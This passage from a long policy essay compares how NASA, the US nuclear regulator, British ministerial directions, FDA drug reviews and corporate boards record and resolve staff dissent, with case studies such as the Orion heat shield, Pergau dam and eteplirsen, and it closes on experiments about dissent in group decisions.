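Isaacman inherited a dispute over the heat shield on the Orion capsule. In 2022, chunks of the shield broke off as the capsule returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon. Jatan's *Moon Monday #257* summarises NASA's explanation that gas had built up inside the material because it wasn't porous enough. For Artemis II, which was to carry four astronauts, NASA kept the same kind of shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce the heating.

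Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, thought this was unsafe and had spent months trying to persuade NASA's leaders, as AccuWeather reported. He no longer worked for NASA, so he couldn't raise a formal dissent and nobody had to write a joint document with him. Isaacman instead arranged a meeting on 8 January 2026 where Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, met the chair of an independent review and the engineers who had investigated the shield. Berger's *Is Orion's heat shield really safe* (2026) explains that Isaacman also invited two reporters, including Berger, for transparency.

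In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, Camarda complains that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision to fly final, and that he himself wasn't going to be allowed to present his case. Berger's report, quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, largely agrees about the order of events. Isaacman began by saying that he had reviewed the data, talked to NASA's engineers and accepted their decision to fly. He hoped the meeting would ease the critics' concerns.

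The reporters were watching Isaacman explain a decision he had already made, and a meeting that starts with the decision is unlikely to change it. That doesn't mean Camarda was right. NASA had studied the shield for years, and its engineers had also looked at what would happen if large pieces came off completely. Their explanation reassured Behind the Black's writer, who had opposed flying a crew. Isaacman also wasn't obliged to reopen the question for every outside expert.

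A safe return wouldn't settle this argument, just as it didn't for STS-121. The recovered heat shield is better evidence, because engineers can compare it with a prediction by Howard Hu, the Orion programme manager. In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, he predicted that the shield would lose some charred material, but much less than on Artemis I.

### What NASA doesn't count

In early 2025 NASA assigned all its civil servants a course called "Empowering Technical Authority and Embracing Formal Dissent", according to NASA Watch's *Janet Petro Honoring Our Commitment to Safety on Day of Remembrance*. That July more than 280 current and former employees sent the interim Administrator, Sean Duffy, a letter they presented as a formal dissent. Daleo reported that they were protesting "rapid and wasteful changes" dictated by the White House. The process doesn't suit such a protest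 very well, because there was no single project decision to review and an Administrator can't easily rule against the president he works for.

It is hard to tell how well the process works on ordinary engineering disputes. NASA claimed in its 2007 training that there were "numerous examples" of dissents that had improved safety or helped a mission succeed, but didn't describe them. Hyde and his two co-presenters each presented a formal dissent at their seminar, including one about an X-ray telescope, so people do use the process for less famous spacecraft. But Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found no central collection of dissents in 2020. Managers weren't required to report them, and the paperwork was scattered across NASA's centres.

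Jurczyk's memo that June required each centre to keep a list of its formal dissents, with their current status and how far up they had gone. Headquarters could combine these lists into a total. NASA has counted the reports to its separate anonymous system for safety hazards, which received at least 808 between 1987 and 2020. A total for formal dissents would show how often people file them, and perhaps how often they succeed. To learn whether the dissenters were right, someone would also have to check afterwards what happened to the part they were worried about, including on flights that landed safely.

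## The US nuclear regulator's differing-opinion programmes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear reactors, has published much more than NASA has about its staff's objections, including counts, survey results and some complete case files. It has two processes for resolving these objections. Employees use the Non-Concurrence Process to object to a draft, and the Differing Professional Opinion process to object to a decision the NRC has already made.

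### How the two procedures work

The Differing Professional Opinion process dates from 1980, the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Any employee or contractor can use it to dispute an official position on a technical, legal or policy question, normally after trying to settle the matter informally. A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The objector explains in writing what is wrong with the position, what could happen if the NRC keeps it, and what the alternatives are. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can have a manager file the objection and carry messages.
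2. The programme's manager checks that the objection qualifies, and may bring the two sides together to look for a quick settlement.
3. If they don't settle, the NRC appoints a panel, normally of three people. The objector can suggest names, and one member should come from that list.
4. The panel and the objector agree on a written summary of the issues. The panel then reads records, interviews people and reports its conclusions. It isn't supposed to consider the objector's qualifications or motives.
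5. The head of the office that took the disputed position, or a deputy, makes a decision and gives written reasons. The panel's report doesn't bind this person.
6. An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, who runs the NRC's staff. Contractors can't appeal.

After the ruling, the objector can ask the NRC to publish the file, with or without his or her name. Managers decide whether to release it and what to black out.

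This procedure is more thorough than those at the State Department and NASA because people from outside the dispute investigate the objection. Its main weakness is step five, where the head of an office normally rules on whether that office made a mistake. The head must give reasons, though, which the objector can compare with the panel's report.

The NRC added the Non-Concurrence Process in 2006. Before issuing a document, staff send the draft to everyone whose agreement they want. An employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft can refuse to concur and explain why on a form. Under a directive from the NRC (2020), the manager above the person who will sign the document oversees the review. Normally nobody can sign until that manager has approved a response. The other reviewers also see the form and can withdraw their own agreement.

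The manager can reject the objection and let the document go out, but if the document goes to the five commissioners who head the agency, the form has to go with it. Under a rule like that, Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, would have learned of the engineers' objection to launching Challenger. Recently, NRC staff proposed changes to reactor inspections and disclosed in the same paper that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors decide whether a problem is more than minor. In March 2026 the NRC announced changes to how it evaluates such problems. The commissioners had a chance to read the objection, though it may not have affected the changes.

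An employee who disagrees with a document can also ask to be taken off the list of people concurring, and the official copy then doesn't mention him. His supervisor is supposed to tell the person signing about the disagreement, but if the supervisor forgets, the document looks unanimous.

### Use and speed

Between 2010 and 2018, according to Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, NRC staff filed almost 15 non-concurrences and a little over three differing professional opinions a year. That is about twice as many objections as diplomats sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel, though the NRC has less than a fifth of the department's staff. Non-concurrences are probably more common than differing professional opinions partly because they take less work and are filed while people can still change the document.

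Use has since fallen. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Mike King, the executive director for operations, put the current total for both procedures at about ten a year or fewer. The fall is as hard to interpret as the Dissent Channel's low counts. The managers and staff interviewed for Harrison's internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), largely agreed that such numbers couldn't measure how well the programmes worked.

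The differing-opinion process has long been slow. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the NRC recommended 120. The delays seem to have bothered objectors less than one might expect. In a 2013 survey, 89% of respondents thought the panel's review was timely, and in 2018 most objectors cared more about whether the procedures worked than about how long they took.

Harrison's review collected more than 400 complaints about the two procedures and led to 20 recommendations, which the NRC planned to carry out in full. One was to let the decision-maker skip the panel if a longer review seemed unnecessary. The 2023 directive is more cautious, allowing smaller panels but letting the decision-maker skip the panel only if they completely agree with the objector. It also set a target of 135 business days (27 weeks) for a ruling and another 77 business days for an appeal. If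 the old 120-day target was in calendar days, the new target for a ruling is more than 50% longer.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its approach to differing opinions in March 2026. Congress had told it to keep any delay they caused in proportion to the safety issue, and a presidential order had called for faster, more efficient regulation.

| Procedure | Before | Target since March 2026 |
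| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days in practice | 11 to 15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | Target of 135 business days, sometimes missed | 11 to 21 business days |

According to Nuclear News, staff now use a screening tool to rank each objection by its importance for safety, and they don't reinvestigate issues the NRC has already addressed. Reviewers put aside their other work until they finish. King said these changes wouldn't make reviews less thorough. In two trials, reviews took an average of 7.5 business days.

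Both trials were non-concurrences and measured speed, so they give little evidence about whether a panel can investigate a hard technical dispute in four weeks. The 2023 directive gave a panel 15 weeks just to write its report. The screening could also cause trouble, because someone has to judge how serious an issue is before anyone investigates it, and the two sides may disagree about precisely that. Managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center would probably have given Roger Boisjoly's worry about the shuttle's seals a low score. Still, a company could hold back an AI model for four weeks while a panel worked, though it would be very unlikely to wait 27 weeks.

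### A success, a defeat and a partial win

In June 2017 NRC staff wrote to the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, about fuel designed to withstand accidents better. Companies wanted to test small numbers of assemblies of this fuel in working reactors. In a presentation to the NRC, Lyman (2018), a critic of the plan, complained that the industry wanted to run these tests without the agency reviewing and approving each one, and that the letter generally supported this. Several NRC employees with long licensing experience agreed, and considered the letter a questionable departure from past practice.

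The staff who objected used both procedures. Michael Markley, the head of a licensing branch, filed a differing professional opinion against the letter, which became case DPO-2018-002. In May 2018 an employee refused to concur with the draft of a second letter meant to clarify the first. When the NRC asked for public comments on that draft, Regez (2018) attached the non-concurrence to her *Comment on FR Doc# 2018-14121* and endorsed it. She lived in Galena, Illinois, and didn't want "fuel experiments in our backyards". Someone like her would have seen a State Department dissent only if it had leaked.

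The NRC at first rejected Markley's objection. He appealed, and in March 2019 he got a reply thanking him and telling him that "several important changes have been made or will be made to our processes". Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that the NRC clarified its policies as a result. This is better evidence than the claims that diplomats' messages led to new policies, because the file is public and identifies the objection as the cause. But the NRC clarified its policies rather than reversing them, so Markley may not have got everything he wanted. The ruling also came 20 months after the letter, and only because he appealed.

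In December 2016 a test wrecked one of the two emergency diesel generators for a reactor at Palo Verde in Arizona. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for ten days with a single generator, but the NRC approved extensions to 62 days so that the owner could make repairs without shutting down. Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the NRC's four regions, filed two differing opinions against the approvals. The panel reported on 5 June 2017, and on 28 June the head of the NRC's reactor office let the approvals stand. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, gives an account of the case in *NRC's Decision Making: 18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong*.

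The 62 days had ended months before the ruling, so the most Pruett could have won was a different decision on the next similar request. Only an objection made before the approval could have kept the reactor from running with one generator.

The reactor had no accident, but this does not show whether the decision was right, just as the safe landing of a shuttle flight did not show whether the two NASA officials who voted against it were wrong. The missing generator would have mattered only if the plant had lost outside power and the remaining generator had then failed, which was improbable over two months.

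A panel can also agree with part of an objection. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) deals with a nuclear plant in Washington State that had mishandled the packing and shipping of radioactive waste. An NRC employee thought the agency had been too quick to accept the plant's own review of the problem. The panel assessed his criticisms one at a time. It agreed with him that the plant had not looked widely enough for similar problems, and wrote that it "could not understand the rationale" for the agency's approval. Because the panel treated each criticism separately, a reader can see which parts of the objection held up, and not only whether the NRC upheld or rejected it overall.

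Nobody can work out a success rate from cases like these. The NRC publishes a file only when the objector asks and managers agree, so the public ones may be unusual. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach write that policy changes, clarifications and commendations for objectors are "not uncommon", but give no figure. Harrison checked staff complaints against the NRC's tracking systems and could confirm the ones about delay, but the systems held no data on the others.

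### What happens to the objectors

In January 2018 the NRC's enforcement office finished a study of reprisals against staff who raise concerns. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains a version with many of the results from objectors blacked out, supposedly to protect their anonymity. Someone then leaked a complete copy of one page to David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had made the request. That page and the agency's other surveys give these results:

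| Who answered | What they reported | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All staff, 2015 | 68% could raise any concern without fear of retaliation | Measures fear, which may be mistaken |
| Users of the Non-Concurrence Process, 2013 | 75% had received a worse performance rating because of it | Few users, who chose whether to answer |
| Filers of differing opinions, 2016 | 100% had suffered some negative consequence | Possibly a single person |

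The last figure is the most widely repeated and the weakest. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, points out that the answer to every question in the 2016 survey was either 100% or 0%. That would happen if only one person had replied, or if several people had agreed about everything. A 2013 survey of filers had percentages such as 11% and 22%, which suggests nine respondents. Lochbaum adds that more than one filer told him privately that they had reported negative consequences, but he doesn't name them or say which survey they answered.

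In 2010, some employees told the NRC's inspector general that their performance ratings had dropped after they refused to concur. Auditors confirmed that in several cases the rating was lower in the next period, but they couldn't prove that the objection was the reason. This is the best evidence here because it comes from personnel records rather than people's impressions. To be convincing, it would still need a comparison with similar colleagues who hadn't objected, since some people's ratings fall in any given year.

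Individual accounts fit the surveys. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three differing opinions, wrote in 2017 that managers had left him out of projects on which he was the agency's expert and refused to support his trips to conferences. He reported one of these refusals as possible retaliation to the inspector general, who declined to investigate. Pruett, himself a senior manager, complained that senior executives had called differing opinions "nuclear bombs" and worried about the bad publicity. A junior engineer who heard such remarks would have had more reason than he did to keep quiet.

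The NRC study found only about five reports of reprisal in the previous three years, though the count was uncertain because no office collected all the reports. Most objectors may have had little to complain about, or they may not have trusted the people who would investigate. The inspector general could pass a complaint back to the managers it was about. Staff also knew what had happened to Lawrence Criscione, an engineer who in 2012 sent Congress a report about the danger that a dam failure posed to a reactor. He was whistleblowing rather than using either procedure, and the inspector general referred him for criminal prosecution. The prosecutor declined to bring a case, and Criscione kept his job.

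Fear seems to have kept some people from objecting. In 2015, about 62% of staff were willing to use the two procedures and about 15% were not. Four fifths of the unwilling group, or roughly one employee in eight, gave fear of the consequences as their reason. The study also estimated that a fifth of the staff thought speaking up could lead to reprisal. When the NRC has found that much fear among workers at a nuclear plant, it has usually treated it as something the plant's managers may need to address.

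The share of NRC staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, though nearly all of the improvement came before 2009. The NRC had no specific procedure for investigating reprisals when the study came out, but by 2023 its personnel office ran one. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach doubt that employees will see such an office as neutral, because it may have been involved in the decision they are complaining about.

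Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they had never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. Markley's case shows that objections sometimes change how the agency works. But objectors suffer most of the personal harm, and a hearing does little to make up for it if someone believes that asking for one damaged his career. If enough of his colleagues believe this too, the panels will have fewer good objections to investigate.

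## British ministers, US drug approvals and company directors

The nuclear regulator publishes the file on a staff member's failed objection only if the objector asks and managers agree. In Britain, by contrast, a minister who overrules a department's top official about spending must do so in writing, and the government normally publishes the letters. The US drug regulator must publish its reviewers' objections to any new drug it approves. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, a director who records a vote against an unlawful dividend can avoid having to repay it. Rules like these settle in advance who will answer for a bad decision. This may make the person who decides more careful, though it also sounds like blame shifting.

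### Ministerial directions

The permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant in a British department, is also its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for its spending. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, lists four tests for that spending. Roughly, it must be lawful and within what Parliament approved (regularity), meet the standards of conduct Parliament expects (propriety), be worth the money (value for money), and pay for something the department can do (feasibility).

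If a proposal fails a test, the accounting officer raises it with the minister. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the officer must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The officer then carries out the policy, and the minister is responsible for it. The papers go to the head of the National Audit Office, who normally passes them to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. According to *Ministerial Directions*, the government's own list, the default since 2011 has been to make directions public. HM Treasury says that if a direction has to stay confidential, the accounting officer shows it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees and explains when it is likely to be published.

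The official therefore can't stop the minister, but can make her sign the direction. The request works like a non-concurrence, and the direction is close to a named risk acceptance, although the minister doesn't have to agree with the official's description of the risk.

Ministerial directions used to be rare. Smith (2000), answering a parliamentary question as a Treasury minister, gave yearly figures that add up to 26 directions since 1990. The Institute for Government counted 55 by early 2015, five of them since the 2010 election. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* gives figures for later years.

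| Period | Directions | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 to July 2000 | 26 | 2.5 |
| July 2000 to May 2010 | about 24 (by subtraction) | 2.4 |
| May 2010 to February 2015 | 5 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 7 |
| 2019 | 5 | 5 |
| 2020 | 19 | 19 |

The rate fell at about the time the government began publishing the letters, perhaps because publicity made ministers more careful. But the government was also cutting spending then, so it probably had fewer doubtful projects to approve. The numbers are also tiny and incomplete. When an MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray (2026), in *Ministerial Powers*, replied for the Treasury that it doesn't publish that information.

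Most of the 19 directions in 2020 were for emergency support to businesses during the pandemic. Others let departments exceed their spending limits. Officials couldn't honestly certify that hurried loans and grants would be good value, and ministers didn't expect them to. The directions moved responsibility from officials to ministers without much disagreement between them.

The published letters also leave out cases where the threat of a direction was enough to change a minister's mind. Durrant, in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, writes that ministers who hear that a policy may be poor value normally look for another option. Peter Riddell, who then ran the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a request for a direction follows "a long period of vigorous argument". If they are right, most of the benefit comes before a minister signs a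 direction. Both men knew Whitehall well, but neither gave a count of the proposals that ministers dropped or changed. Riddell also stated the blame-shifting account directly, saying that the permanent secretary's aim is to get a direction as protection before a parliamentary committee.

### The Pergau dam

In 1991 Tim Lankester, the permanent secretary of Britain's aid department, objected to spending £234 million on a hydroelectric dam at Pergau in Malaysia. His economists thought the dam was a very expensive way to generate electricity. But Margaret Thatcher had offered the money as prime minister in 1989, while Britain was negotiating a large arms sale to Malaysia. The Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, thought breaking her promise would damage relations, so he gave Lankester a written direction, and the project went ahead.

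The public learned of the objection when the National Audit Office reported on the dam in 1993. A campaign group, the World Development Movement, took Hurd to court. In November 1994 the High Court ruled the funding unlawful, because the aid budget was for sound development projects and the government's own advisers had found this one economically unsound. The government had to find money for the dam outside the aid budget, and the dam was still built.

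Lankester had objected that the dam was bad value, not that paying for it was illegal. His objection didn't change the decision in 1991, but it left a record that outsiders could use to challenge it three years later. The blame went to the right person, since Hurd had made the choice and Lankester had only carried it out. Hurd knew he would have to answer for the decision and signed anyway. He may have considered it carefully and still thought relations with Malaysia were worth the money.

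### How often drug reviewers disagree

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists each review a company's application to sell a new drug. The agency must publish their reviews within 30 days of approving the drug, along with any memos from its leaders explaining the decision.

In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval of Novel Therapeutic Agents* (2020), MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues searched the published files of all 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They counted any case where reviewers or leaders disagreed about whether to approve the drug, which patients it was for, or what conditions to attach.

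| Subject of disagreement | Drugs | Share of the 174 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to approve | 12 | 6.9% |
| Which patients the drug was for | 10 | 5.7% |
| Conditions, warnings, label wording and similar | 35 | 20.1% |
| Any of these | 42 | 24.1% |

Some drugs appear in more than one row. Most of the disagreements were between specialists in different disciplines, or between specialists and leaders. Only 18 of 155 were within a single discipline, so the FDA would record far fewer objections if it consulted only one kind of expert.

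The study can't show how often objectors win, because it covers 174 drugs that the FDA approved and none that objectors persuaded the agency to reject. Eleven of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute came with a requirement for further study or a plan to manage risks. The objectors may have won those conditions, but the FDA attaches similar ones to many drugs that nobody opposed. MacGregor and colleagues didn't check whether the disputed drugs later turned out worse.

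They worried that this evidence might disappear, because the FDA had recently begun to replace the separate reviews with a single integrated one. The integrated review may be easier to read, but it gives a lone reviewer who disagrees less room to explain why.

### The fight over eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Boys who have it can't make dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells, and they usually die between their teens and thirties. In 2015 a small company, Sarepta, applied to sell eteplirsen, which was supposed to help about 13% of patients make a shortened form of the protein. No treatment aimed at the cause of the disease was on the market.

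In *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, Borio (2016), the FDA's acting chief scientist, used the agency's files and interviews to reconstruct the argument that followed. The company's main trial had only 12 boys and failed on its chief measure, how far they could walk in six minutes. After three and a half years, reviewers couldn't distinguish the boys' progress from that of untreated patients elsewhere. A 2013 article had reported a dramatic rise in dystrophin, but everyone at the FDA later agreed that the article was misleading. Better tests showed that the boys had on average 0.93% of a healthy person's dystrophin after 180 weeks on the drug.

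The FDA can give a drug accelerated approval if it changes a laboratory measurement in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company then has to run further trials. Nobody knew how much dystrophin was enough to benefit patients. In May 2016 the reviewers asked their superiors to wait for muscle samples from a second trial. The samples showed that dystrophin had risen by an average of between 0.22% and 0.32% of the normal level, depending on how one treated values too small to measure, and eight of the 12 boys gained 0.25% or less. The increase was statistically significant, so the drug was having some effect on dystrophin.

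Ellis Unger, the director of the office responsible for the review, didn't think two or three parts in a thousand were reasonably likely to help anyone. The review team unanimously agreed. They thought the dose was probably too low and wanted the company to test one at least four times higher than any in its trials. Unger also argued that approval would give families false hope, discourage the development of better drugs, and set a precedent for approving others on equally thin evidence. The FDA's outside advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval.

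Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled them all. She accepted that the data had serious flaws but didn't want to hold them against the patients. She argued that regulators worry too much about approving a drug that doesn't work and too little about rejecting one that does, since the second mistake mostly harms dying patients. She judged that small amounts of dystrophin probably mattered. She also told Borio's board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that without approval it would run out of money to study this drug and similar ones.

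Woodcock may have handled the objections badly even if she was right about the drug. She had been leaning towards approval since 2014. On 4 May 2016, before she had seen even drafts of the reviews, she told the reviewers that she meant to approve it. When she circulated her own draft in July, only three people commented, and only one of them criticised her conclusions. Another reviewer, who knew the research on dystrophin levels well, found new arguments in the draft but kept quiet because the decision seemed final. Woodcock signed her decision two days before Unger finished writing his.

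Unger appealed on 18 July. He and Woodcock agreed to skip a preliminary review of the science by a panel of experts, which might have taken another 50 working days and would only have produced advice to Woodcock. The appeal board, which Borio chaired, could rule only on whether Unger had been given a fair chance to make his case. It found that he had, partly through his own persistence, although it feared that Woodcock's early involvement had discouraged debate. It also noted that nobody had formally reviewed his scientific argument. If anyone had weighed it, it was Woodcock, who had "resolved the conflict in her own favor". The board urged the FDA's Commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or find experts to do it. Borio added her own opinion that the data weren't good enough.

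When the FDA approved the drug that September, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that Califf had deferred to Woodcock. Califf told an industry conference that he hadn't wanted a political appointee to interfere in a drug approval, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. That is a respectable reason, but it meant that nobody independent had to decide whether Unger was right in his appeal. The NRC's panels at least give an objector an outside opinion on the disputed point.

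### What happened to the drug

The FDA published the whole dispute, so anyone can compare the arguments with what came later. Later approvals support Unger's worry about precedent. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that he challenged Califf's view that the approval wouldn't set a new one. By 2021 the FDA had approved three more drugs of the same kind because they produced small increases in dystrophin. It initially rejected the first of these, golodirsen, in 2019. Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* describes Unger's objection to approving another drug on the same evidence, this time with possible kidney damage. His earlier objection may have helped to delay golodirsen's approval, but Sarepta appealed the rejection and won.

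It is still uncertain whether eteplirsen works. Moriyama, Moriyama and Yokota (2026) review the later studies in *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy*. A trial with 79 boys again found dystrophin at well under 1% of normal. Boys on the drug seem to lose walking and breathing ability more slowly than untreated boys, and in one comparison they lived a median of 5.4 years longer. The drug may not be the cause, because these comparisons use patients from outside the trials, and boys who get a weekly infusion from specialists may also get better care in other ways.

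The closest thing to a proper test was a trial of golodirsen and another Sarepta drug, casimersen, in 228 boys. After 96 weeks, boys on the drugs did not climb stairs significantly faster than boys on a placebo. BioPharma Dive reported in November 2025 that Sarepta blamed the pandemic for the result. The result is some evidence against eteplirsen, which works in the same way, but eteplirsen is a different drug for boys with different mutations.

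For eteplirsen itself, the FDA required only a trial of higher doses. The trial compares the approved dose with doses of 100 and 200 milligrams per kilogram, so the reviewers eventually got the high-dose test they had wanted. According to DataLookout's *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen*, which tracks changes to the official trial register, the trial finished on 7 September 2026, almost exactly ten years after the approval. If the highest dose works much better, Unger's team was right that the company had been testing doses that were too low. If all three doses give the same result, the trial won't show whether they all work or none does, because no group gets a placebo.

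### Directors who vote no

Company directors have a more personal reason to record dissent, because it can protect them from liability. Under section 174 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, directors who wilfully or negligently approve an unlawful dividend, or an unlawful purchase of the company's own shares, are liable for the full amount, with interest, for six years. They are liable to the company, or to its creditors if it dissolves or becomes insolvent. A director who voted against the payment or missed the meeting can avoid this liability by having his or her dissent entered in the minutes, either at the time or immediately after learning of the payment.

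The section treats a silent director as one who agreed. At the Challenger teleconference, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed and nobody spoke. If a Thiokol engineer had been personally liable unless he objected on the record, he would have had a strong reason to answer. Because of the time limit, a director can't wait to see whether the company goes bankrupt and then claim to have had doubts. But the director doesn't have to explain the objection or try to stop the payment.

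This exemption is narrow and wouldn't apply if a director of Anthropic, a Delaware company, voted against releasing a dangerous model. In lawsuits over other kinds of decision, Delaware courts look at what each director did, so a recorded vote against the release would still be useful evidence.

Since late 2004, China's stock exchanges have required listed companies to disclose how independent directors vote and why they object. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), by Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao, uses these disclosures for 2004 to 2012. It compares directors who sat on the same board and voted on the same proposals, because badly run companies probably attract more objections, which would distort a comparison between companies. Directors with more at stake in their careers were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later got more seats on other boards and were less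 likely to be punished by regulators. Shareholders, lenders and regulators also reacted to the objections, and Jiang, Wan and Zhao concluded that this improved how the companies were run.

The lower risk of punishment suggests that dissent protected the directors, and the reactions of lenders and regulators suggest that it also did some good. However, Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna found in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2016) that Chinese directors tended to object in the last 60 days before they or the chair left, and many apparently waited until objecting could do them little harm.

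### When moving the blame helps

Transferring responsibility is sometimes right because the wrong person held it to begin with. If officials had to answer for projects that ministers chose, ministers could be reckless and leave officials with the blame, and officials would have a reason to block anything risky. A direction puts the blame on the minister, who has the power to decide, and officials don't have to pretend to agree. At the Challenger teleconference, NASA got Thiokol to reverse its advice and sign a recommendation to launch. Under a rule like the British one, a NASA manager would have had to write that he was launching against the contractor's advice, which George Hardy had just said he wouldn't do. In 2006 Michael Griffin did overrule two senior colleagues openly, and he had to explain his decision before the launch.

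Psychologists have found some evidence that having to justify a decision improves it, though only under certain conditions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People thought more self-critically if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. People who had already committed themselves tended to look for reasons they had been right. In most of these experiments volunteers did small tasks, so the results are only a rough guide to ministers. Still, Thatcher had promised the money for Pergau two years before Hurd signed, and Woodcock had been leaning towards approval for two years before she wrote her reasons down. Signing probably came too late to change Hurd's mind or Woodcock's.

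Requiring a signature also helps only if the signer worries about the right mistake. Woodcock signed her decision knowing that the FDA would publish the objections, but this didn't make her more cautious about weak evidence. She was more worried about denying dying boys a drug that might work, which their parents and members of Congress were urging her to approve. Someone who must sign for an override will be careful about whatever she expects to be blamed for. A chief executive who expects more trouble from a late product than from an unsafe one could consider the decision carefully and still sign for the release of an unsafe product.

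Even a minister who worries about the right kind of mistake may have changed jobs before the consequences appear. Alok Sharma issued several of the 2020 directions as business secretary, but he had left that post by the time Civil Service World reported on them in early 2021.

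## Experiments on dissent in groups and data from company hotlines

The cases involving ministers, drug reviewers and shuttle engineers have no control groups. Nobody can rerun the Pergau decision, for example, without Tim Lankester's objection to see what Douglas Hurd would have done. Psychologists can make this kind of comparison on a small scale by giving many groups the same problem and arranging for disagreement in only some of them. Other researchers have studied companies whose employees use hotlines heavily or have less to fear from losing their jobs.

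### Hidden profiles

The most relevant experiments use a task called a hidden profile. Each group member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The facts each person holds favour a wrong choice, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling them. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first such experiment in 1985. When everyone had all the facts, 83% of their groups chose the best option, but only 18% did when the facts were split among members.

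In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked students in Munich to choose a pilot for an airline. Each of the four candidates had ten attributes, such as good concentration or a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes per candidate, which the researchers had selected so that C looked worse than the others. In trial runs, 87% of students picked C when they saw the full list, and 11% did when they saw a partial one.

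The students memorised their lists, privately wrote down their favourite candidate and then handed everything in. The researchers used those answers to put the students into groups of three, so they could control who disagreed with whom. They told every group that its members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best. Each group had to decide unanimously.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose C |
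| --- | --- | --- |
| All three members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that started out unanimous. The groups that disagreed were therefore more likely to mention C's strengths, even if nobody had arrived preferring C. Members of one unanimous group told each other their favourite and chose him without mentioning any facts.

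If this also happens in companies, a manager who only counts her staff's false alarms underestimates their value. An engineer may be wrong about why a product is dangerous, but arguing with him may still reveal a different problem that nobody had noticed.

The evidence for this is fairly thin, though, because only 14 groups in the first two rows chose C. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues calculated that chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. An exact test on the same counts, which suits small numbers better, gives about 6.5%. Stasser and Titus had earlier found that 12% of the groups they set up to disagree solved the problem, compared with 24% of the others, possibly because they tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, which usually didn't work. At most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended mix of opinions.

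The benefit of having someone who preferred C is larger and more certain, though students who picked C from a misleading list may also have been slightly better at the task. These students had no better information than their partners and couldn't have proved at the start that C was best. They helped mainly by keeping the group talking about C. Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position before the Challenger launch. He was right about the seals but couldn't quantify his concern. His managers then made the decision without the engineers, which ended a discussion that might have supplied the missing facts.

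### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

When everyone in an organisation agrees, its leaders can still appoint a devil's advocate, as Israeli military intelligence did after the 1973 war. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well this works. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which people discussed how much compensation someone should get. Each participant learned that two others agreed with her that the amount should be low. In one version, a third person agreed too. In the others, he argued for a high amount, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. Nemeth scripted his arguments, which were identical in both cases.

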